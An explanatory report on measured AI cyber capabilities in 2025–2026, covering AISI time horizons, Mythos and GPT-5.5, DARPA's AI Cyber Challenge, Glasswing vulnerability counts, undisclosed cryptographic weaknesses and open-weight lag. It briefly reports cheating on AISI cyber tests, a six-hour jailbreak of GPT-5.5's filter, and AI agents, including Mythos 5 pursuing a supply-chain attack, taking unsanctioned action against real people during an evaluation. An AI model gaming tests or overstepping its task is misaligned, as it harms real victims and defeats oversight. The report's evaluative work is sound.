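AISI's "cyber time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, that a model can complete unaided at a given success rate. The December 2025 trends report used a 50% success rate, while the May post used 80%. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

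To calculate this, AISI gives each capture-the-flag task a human completion time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. It then runs a model on all the tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. Finally, AISI plots the best models' horizons by release date and estimates how long the horizon takes to double.

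AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, which means the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year rather than a little under threefold. Leaving out any single model moved the newer estimate, which counts from late 2024, only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that does similar work on general programming tasks, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months.

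Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then both well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend, and its tests had become too easy to measure how far above the trend the models were. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. A horizon is calculated from the drop in a model's success rate as tasks get longer, and there is no such drop if the model hardly ever fails.

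AISI has only two cyber ranges, so it leaves them out of the horizon calculation. The horizon therefore measures skill at self-contained puzzles rather than at whole attacks.

### What a larger computing budget reveals

AISI capped each attempt in its horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones. That is a small budget for a current model. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported work with Irregular showing that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

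Each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the returns diminish. But an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI only about $10 on average and always less than $60, which even a petty criminal could afford.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* later showed that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher cap also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones. The 14-hour figure is rough because it is longer than any task in the test.

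A low token limit can hide what models are able to do on The Last Ones. No model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for Mythos. AISI allowed 100 million, and performance was still improving at that limit. Mythos and GPT-5.5 had the same limit, so it doesn't obviously favour either, but both models' results probably understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could achieve.

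The cheating that AISI found in its cyber tests could cause an error in the other direction.

### Whether Mythos was a real jump

Epoch's review, published on 11 June, is the most careful public attempt to determine whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch assessed finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills and reached a different conclusion for each.

To measure exploitation ability, Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The restricted version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

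Much of the Mythos lead came from newer tests that the best models had not yet saturated. On older benchmarks, both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference. One of the newer tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, with standard protections switched on. The model gets a description of each flaw, so the test measures only how far the model can exploit it. Epoch concluded that Mythos was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. "Much" may be slightly too strong, because the two intervals overlap a little and some of the scores come from the developers. But the result fits GPT-5.5's failure in OpenAI's own exploit test.

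The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organizations and found that the total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model could explain the increase, but Anthropic had also just given out up to $100 million in credits for this kind of search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding.

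Two cases made Epoch doubt that Mythos was a large advance in finding software flaws. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that AI tools had reportedly already scanned. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos worked better than the earlier tools. The startup AISLE also claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw that someone else has found may be easier than finding it.

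Mythos raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging how serious a flaw was, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. Epoch thought the practical gain in discovery probably came from these improvements. They save human time, which is valuable if checking and patching are the bottleneck.

Schneier's headline and Epoch's conclusion are therefore compatible. GPT-5.5 may well have been as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, but Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly because of its ability to exploit them.

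Other sceptics objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its evidence. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a reader who said the announcement "smells overhyped", because outsiders could not test the model and Anthropic had not made clear what part humans played in finding the flaws. This complaint was fair in early April, but it became weaker once AISI published its tests and Glasswing partners described their own experience. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as capable as elite security researchers, though it said Mythos had not found any entirely new class of flaw. The partners are not disinterested judges, since they had free use of the model, but they do know their own code.

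The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that Mythos fit the existing trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. He still supported Glasswing because he thought models had become dangerously good at hacking. The debate often conflated whether a model was on trend with whether it was safe to release, but a model can be on trend and still be the first that is too dangerous to release without stronger protection.

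In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin replied to critics who thought his video on the model was too alarmist, and put himself at "50/50" on the title question. Willison found the risks credible and called extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. Willison's view seems right given what Anthropic knew in April. If Anthropic overestimated the danger, the public waited a couple of months for a better model, but Anthropic could not have taken back a general release that gave criminals working exploits for common software.

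### From restricted access to filters

Anthropic intended the restriction to be temporary. Its plan in April was to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model and eventually offer models as strong as Mythos to everyone. On 2 June, it wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to the general public would require highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet.

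One week later, Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, released to the public for general use, has safeguards that block it from doing tasks in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners, starting with those in Glasswing.

The two announcements are probably consistent, although they appear to conflict. On 2 June, Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to hinder defenders. A filter that blocks much of cybersecurity can be strong without being precise. Anthropic had released the model to the public but was still withholding its cyber abilities. The public version is only as safe as its filter, and AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 shows why a developer might hesitate to rely on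 a filter.

The US government also issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October, Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, through an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals can now apply for one of three tiers of access with fewer restrictions, and Glasswing members move into the Specialized Access tier.

This is close to what OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 in April, when it gave the public a filtered model and applied fewer filters for people who could show that they were defenders. OpenAI released its model widely and then expanded the scheme for verified users, while Anthropic began with about 50 organizations and widened access as its safeguards improved.

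Vetting users does not prevent a model from causing harm while working for an approved user. AISI was the sort of trusted user that restricted access is meant for, but in 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In October, it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) during that incident.

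## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and the record of AI-found vulnerabilities

In August 2025, seven automated systems competed to find and repair flaws in real open-source software. Together they found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted, as well as 18 that were already in the software.

This was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a health research agency. The results don't rate any single model, but unlike most evidence about AI and vulnerabilities, they can be compared with a known total, the number of flaws the organizers planted. Nobody knows how many flaws everyday software contains, so the much larger counts from 2026 are harder to interpret.

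### How the competition worked

DARPA held the AI Cyber Challenge to develop systems that could secure open-source software, which is code that anyone can read and reuse. Hospitals, banks and utilities depend on it. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016 had produced systems that could find, exploit and patch flaws by themselves, but only in simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper by the AI Cyber Challenge's winning team. The new contest used real projects, such as curl, which transfers data, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. Finalists had to publish their systems' code.

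Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final in *SoK*, using the competition's records, the systems' code and discussions with every team. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that finished second.

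The organizers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, basing them on real flaws from the past, so that a model couldn't recall the answers from its training. They hid 33 in complete projects and 30 in batches of recent changes, which imitated a developer submitting new code. The batches with planted flaws had between 163 and 1,407 changed lines, far fewer than Wireshark's 4.9 million lines. Every scored project also came with a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs into the code. The systems therefore had more help than someone starting with an unfamiliar program.

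The scoring reflected how much work each submission would save a maintainer.

| Submission | What the system had to provide | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A fix that removes the flaw without breaking the program | 3 to 6 |
| Assessment | A verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A correct grouping of the submissions that concern one flaw | −7 to 7 |

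Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and systems also lost points for inaccuracy. A system lost about 6% of its points on a challenge if half its submissions were correct, and 13% if only 40% were. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. By that formula, a system that was wrong one time in five would lose less than 0.2%. This penalty probably understates the burden that wrong submissions would place on a volunteer who has to check every report.

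### What the systems found and what it cost

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA (2024) reported that systems at the semifinal a year earlier had found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, which were 37% and 25% of the total.

Some accounts of the final, including Cybersecurity Dive's, give lower success rates of 77% for finding planted flaws and 61% for patching them, because DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. The 68% patch rate is a share of all 63, although DARPA's text describes it as a share of the flaws the systems identified. The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found.

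Of the 18 real flaws, 12 were in projects written in Java and six in projects written in C. The maintainers independently found and fixed one of the C flaws during the contest. The teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java projects.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task" and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison understates the cost of finding a flaw. DARPA's slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* show that $152 is the cost of one successful submission of any kind, and one flaw could produce several. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws. That figure excludes two years of engineering, but it includes the cost of patching and of several teams finding the same flaw, so one efficient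 system might cost much less per flaw.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Trail of Bits won $3 million, and Theori, a team of AI researchers and security professionals from the US and South Korea, won $1.5 million.

### Why the score does not rate a model

All seven systems used fuzzing, an old technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. They added language models in very different ways. Team Atlanta combined many independent methods, including eight patching agents. Trail of Bits divided the work into small steps, used language models only where conventional tools fell short, and avoided the most advanced reasoning models. Five of the seven systems used software that could send requests to models from several companies.

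The academic team 42-b3yond-6ug built one of the best systems at finding flaws. It relied mainly on fuzzing and used models for supporting jobs, such as writing initial inputs for the fuzzers. The team earned 70.1 points for proofs of vulnerability, second only to Team Atlanta's 79.6, but finished sixth overall because it lost most of its points for patches to a bug in its submission software.

Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the gap in final scores to reliability. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems largely stopped scoring partway through, probably after one challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Fewer than a third of Theori's patches were correct, which brought the largest accuracy penalty in the contest. Without that penalty,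 Theori would have come second. The final scores are therefore weak evidence of whose language model was better at security.

Only $82,000 of the $359,000 spent went to language models. Measuring a model's contribution would require running the same system with a different model, or with none, which the competition wasn't designed to do.

The contest also stopped well short of testing attacks. An input that crashes a program proves that a flaw exists, but an attacker usually needs much more to take control of the machine, so the results provide very little evidence of whether the systems could write working exploits.

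### From Big Sleep to thousands of reports

The only real flaw that systems found at the 2024 semifinal was in SQLite, a small database inside most phones and web browsers. Google says that discovery prompted its researchers to try their own AI agent, Big Sleep, on SQLite. Big Sleep is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days.

In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep had found a more serious SQLite flaw, which an attacker might have been able to exploit. The developers fixed it the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release. Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. In August 2025, a few days before the DARPA final, Google announced Big Sleep's first 20 vulnerabilities, in projects such as the video library FFmpeg.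 A human expert had checked each report before Google sent it.

The best models' scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85%, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. A post on Openwall (2026), a site for security professionals, quoted these figures at the time. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches.

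These counts omit flaws that companies find in their own products. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly so that large software makers could find such flaws first. Its early update on Project Glasswing said that Palo Alto Networks had shipped over five times its usual number of patches in one release. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, noted that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. OpenAI also found zero-days while testing Astra.

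### What maintainers made of the reports

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, has been the best-known critic of AI-written vulnerability reports. In July 2025 he published a post, *Death by a thousand slops*, about reports that looked professional but described flaws that didn't exist. Volunteers can spend hours refuting a report that took a minute to send. In October 2025 he was much more positive about AI tools, after a researcher used several to compile a long list of possible problems in curl that led to dozens of fixes. But the poor reports kept coming, and curl stopped paying bounties in January 2026 to remove the incentive to send them.

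Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that maintainers had gone from receiving "mostly slop" to high-quality bug reports. It cited Stenberg's 2025 post as evidence of the slop and a message on a Linux mailing list as evidence of the improvement.

Stenberg's experience with Anthropic's own reports is less encouraging. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, recounted that in May only one of Mythos Preview's five findings in curl had proved to be a vulnerability. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg had received 45 reports through Glasswing by November. Curl had published 34 of them. It had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. It had therefore confirmed about a quarter of the 25 it had assessed.

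Curl is unusually well audited. The result was very different for the encryption library wolfSSL, which accounts for 13 of the vulnerability records that Anthropic had made public by November, including a critical one. Generalizing from either project would be a mistake.

Even when a flaw is real, maintainers often consider it less serious than the model did. KIberblick cited an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. Anthropic has acknowledged that some maintainers find its severity ratings inflated. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

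### What the Glasswing counts include

On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) tracks findings from the first suspicion to the patch. The table gives the totals for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | Claude produced a crash or a theory about a flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm tried to reproduce it |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm judged the flaw to be real |
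| Reported | 5,087 | The maintainer received a report |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer responded |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainer released a fix |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed findings. No outside firm reviewed these reports, and Anthropic warns that they may include false positives. The other 1,862 reports went through the outside firms, which had confirmed 6,009 findings. Some of the unreported findings will be duplicates, but Anthropic says it also has many confirmed flaws it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

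Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed. The reviewed findings are only 17% of the 37,966 candidates, so the rate can't be applied to all of them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also counts flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix as true positives. The rate is therefore a reasonable measure of whether Claude can recognize a flaw, but not of how many useful discoveries it made. It also doesn't conflict with curl's much lower rate if curl's reports came from Anthropic's new scanner, as VulnCheck's account suggests, because that scanner leaves the checking to maintainers.

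Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reviewed the same data and called the result "a staggering failure". VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) focuses on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of 7,349 findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed. It had reported another 4,866 that it had not marked as fixed, and had yet to report 193. The rest were 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

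Anthropic gives two counts of fixed flaws. The ledger marks 217 entries as "fixed", while the dashboard's count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a patch, even if the maintainer never replied. The larger number seems the better measure of how many flaws maintainers have repaired. It is about 12% of reports, up from 6% in May.

That is still low, but many of the reports were new. The ledger had only 2,736 entries in early September, so most of those on the November list had appeared within the previous eight weeks. Garrity also divides the fixes by all 37,966 candidates in places, which is unfair because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Poireault's article describes 5,276 ledger entries as validated, which is too favorable because most of the reports had no outside review.

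Garrity's point about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Anthropic pays six security firms to check findings and still can't keep up, and most open-source projects have far fewer people. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in vulnerability data, as KIberblick noted, but its figures largely match Anthropic's.

A patch is the best sign in the table that a finding mattered, but it doesn't prove that Claude found the flaw first. In an earlier review of the ledger, VulnCheck found cases where the patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. The startup AISLE had found and fixed one flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. Such a finding shows that the model can spot a real flaw in important software, but the flaw was no longer a zero-day when Anthropic reported it.

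Anthropic has made part of this record checkable. For each finding, its ledger contains a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full description that doesn't reveal what the description says. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or how much people helped to find it.

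The totals also combine results from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Like the DARPA scores, they reflect the work of a whole operation, in this case several models, six firms and Anthropic's own staff.

### How many flaws attackers use

Most publicly known vulnerabilities receive a CVE number, an identifier in an international catalogue. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by 9 November. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the total passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the number for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

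The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but the number exploited has risen because the total is much larger. If the 1.4% applies to both years, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. Some of the increase could come from better detection.

VulnCheck credited Anthropic with finding 442 CVEs and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. The expected number would be about six at the general exploitation rate for CVEs. Garrity took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The low rate is some evidence that these flaws are less attractive to attackers than average, though the numbers are small and many of the flaws are recent.

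But the exploitation rate is weak evidence of what the model could do with a flaw. Anthropic reports its findings privately so that maintainers can fix them before attackers learn about them, and if that works, few will ever be exploited. Attackers can also rely on older flaws, as they did in the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC described in November. Attackers might therefore have used only two of these 442 flaws whether the model could write exploits for hundreds of them or for very few.

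### Cryptographic weaknesses that the companies won't describe

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They wrote in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics. Organizations will therefore have to replace the algorithms, which is much slower than patching a program. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

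They also wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Outsiders could examine Anthropic's earlier cryptographic work much more easily. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that the HAWK attack was very easy to verify because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the secret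 keys. The AES result was a subtler improvement in speed, and even if a computer verified a proof of it, experts would still have to check that the proof was of the right statement.

The public first heard about the December findings from governments. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quoted the agency's explanation that frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". That night, eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but did not mention a discovery.

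Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published unrelated research on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the warning as following from that research. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the discovery behind the warning concerned other algorithms that are now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quoted him as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He expected exploitation to remain a matter for national security rather than ordinary crime.

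The confirmation makes it much less likely that the companies were exaggerating or had made a mathematical mistake. The NCSC can consult expert cryptographers and doesn't sell AI models. Whitehouse also vouched for the discovery two days before Anthropic and OpenAI publicly claimed it. Like a maintainer's confirmation of a software flaw, this confirmation came from outside the companies making the claim, and it is probably the best evidence the public can get while the details are secret.

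Whitehouse's confirmation is also weaker than a maintainer's because it may rest on the same analysis as the American statement. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not say that British experts had reproduced it. When journalists asked who had made the discovery, he referred them to the NSA. His confirmation supports the claim that a weakness exists, but not that an AI model found it, and it doesn't show how much the companies' researchers contributed.

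The severity is also uncertain. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal". He advised people to assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods for setting up secure connections. Bloomingbit reported that, according to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a version common in online finance. The NCSC left its timetable unchanged, with the most important systems due to move by the end of 2030. These responses are compatible with a serious weakness that takes time or great resources to exploit, but are too vague to support a capability rating for either company's model.

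Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement doesn't include a hash of their findings, although Anthropic publishes hashes for software flaws. A hash would have let outsiders confirm, once the details are public, what each company knew in December 2026.

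## Open-weight models tested by the British and US governments

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber capability and released it with monitoring and identity checks. Four months later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which does about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short hacking tasks. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without monitoring or identity checks.

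That comparison comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. Between them, AISI and CAISI tested four Chinese open-weight models in 2026: DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

### Why access controls don't carry over

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, and customers send requests to servers that the companies control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, change it or pass it on.

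Most safeguards on closed models depend on that control. A company can monitor conversations, filter requests and ban users only because the requests go through its systems. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, so that protection comes with the download, but AISI warns that people who have the weights can often undo it easily. The developer also can't withdraw copies already downloaded.

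Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run a model without sending patient data to anyone, and no company can change or discontinue the hospital's copy. Some safety research requires access to the weights.

### What the developers have published about cyber risk

The developers of DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not appear to have published cyber ratings comparable to OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) records that Z.ai had advertised the model's coding ability but reported no results on cyber or safeguards benchmarks. The government evaluations of V4-Pro and Kimi K3 mention no rating by DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer. Those evaluations did not survey company policy, so this is only moderately good evidence that no rating exists.

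Z.ai disclosed much more in August, when it announced GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company published the model's scores on CyberGym, which tests how well models find flaws, and ExploitBench, which tests how well they exploit them. Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights by about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen safeguards, while selected partners tried the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

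Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the model's cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so the company can only have been surprised by how well the training worked.

Z.ai took these precautions without rating the model's cyber capabilities, and it doesn't seem to have said what result would have made it keep the weights private. Anthropic had no formal threshold for Mythos Preview either, but it could still change its mind later. Z.ai conceded that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used them. Z.ai's plan to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users can therefore work only on services it controls.

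### The British study

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each may have been the most capable open model at hacking when it came out. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it. V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

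The open models did worse on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not among the best closed models at hacking even then.

AISI summarized these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months. That slightly understates V4-Pro's lag, since its result on the range implies more than seven months. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence, partly because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

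AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's figures come from internal tests, so outsiders can't easily check how much the gap has narrowed. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which supports the more recent figure. It had rated V4-Pro less highly. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) describes a CAISI estimate from May that covered coding, science and mathematics as well as cyber.

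### How the lag is calculated

AISI looks for a closed model that performed about as well as the open one and counts the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2 came out in June and Opus 4.6 in February, so the lag is four months.

CAISI puts the models on a common scale using item response theory, a method from exam marking. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so models that took different sets of tests can be compared. A lead of D points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10^(D/400). If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has about a 91% chance (odds of 10 to 1). CAISI can then look up when US models reached the open model's score.

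The lag measures how long open models took to reach a level that closed models had already passed. It can't be added to today's date to predict when open models will reach the current frontier.

Suppose closed models score 40 in October, 50 in February and 80 in April, and an open model scores 50 in June. The open model is four months behind, but its June score doesn't show whether that lag will grow. If open models then gain 10 points every four months, they will need another year to reach 80, and the lag will be 14 months. If they go from 50 to 80 in two months, as the closed models did, they could reach 80 by August and still be four months behind.

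Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, but by July the best open model had only matched closed models from February. AISI therefore wrote that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK's AISI and the US's CAISI tested the model between those dates. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found its cyber capabilities better than GLM-5.2's but well below those of the best US models.

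| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws exploited to run code of the model's choice | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The second row matters most for an attacker, because running code of their choice is the most severe outcome ExploitBench measures. Kimi K3 made partial progress on many flaws but never got that far. The Decoder confirms that GLM-5.2 also failed to achieve a full exploit. The US average comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

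Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. AISI had said nearly the same about Mythos Preview in April, so by that measure Kimi K3 was only about three months behind. By average steps completed, it was closer to Opus 4.6, which had averaged 16 steps and was five months old. One success in ten is weak evidence, since the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is about 2% to 40%.

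The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They tested the US models with system-level safeguards off, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards were never found to stop it from attempting an attack. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that the model was clearly more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks but had no verified solutions on a harder set of challenges.

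TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. AISI had planned to run Kimi K3 through the same tests as the other two models once the weights were released. By late November, AISI's blog listed no such follow-up and no test of GLM-5.3.

### Whether GLM-5.3 matched the April jump

CAISI tested GLM-5.3 and published its assessment on 17 September. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind the leading US systems. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the lag for open-weight models at 6 to 7 months.

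| Open model | Tester | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, reported by Signal and Syntax | Cyber and other fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Cyber range | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyber range | Just under 7 months |
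| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, reported by AsiaOne | Cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI (Barry) | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

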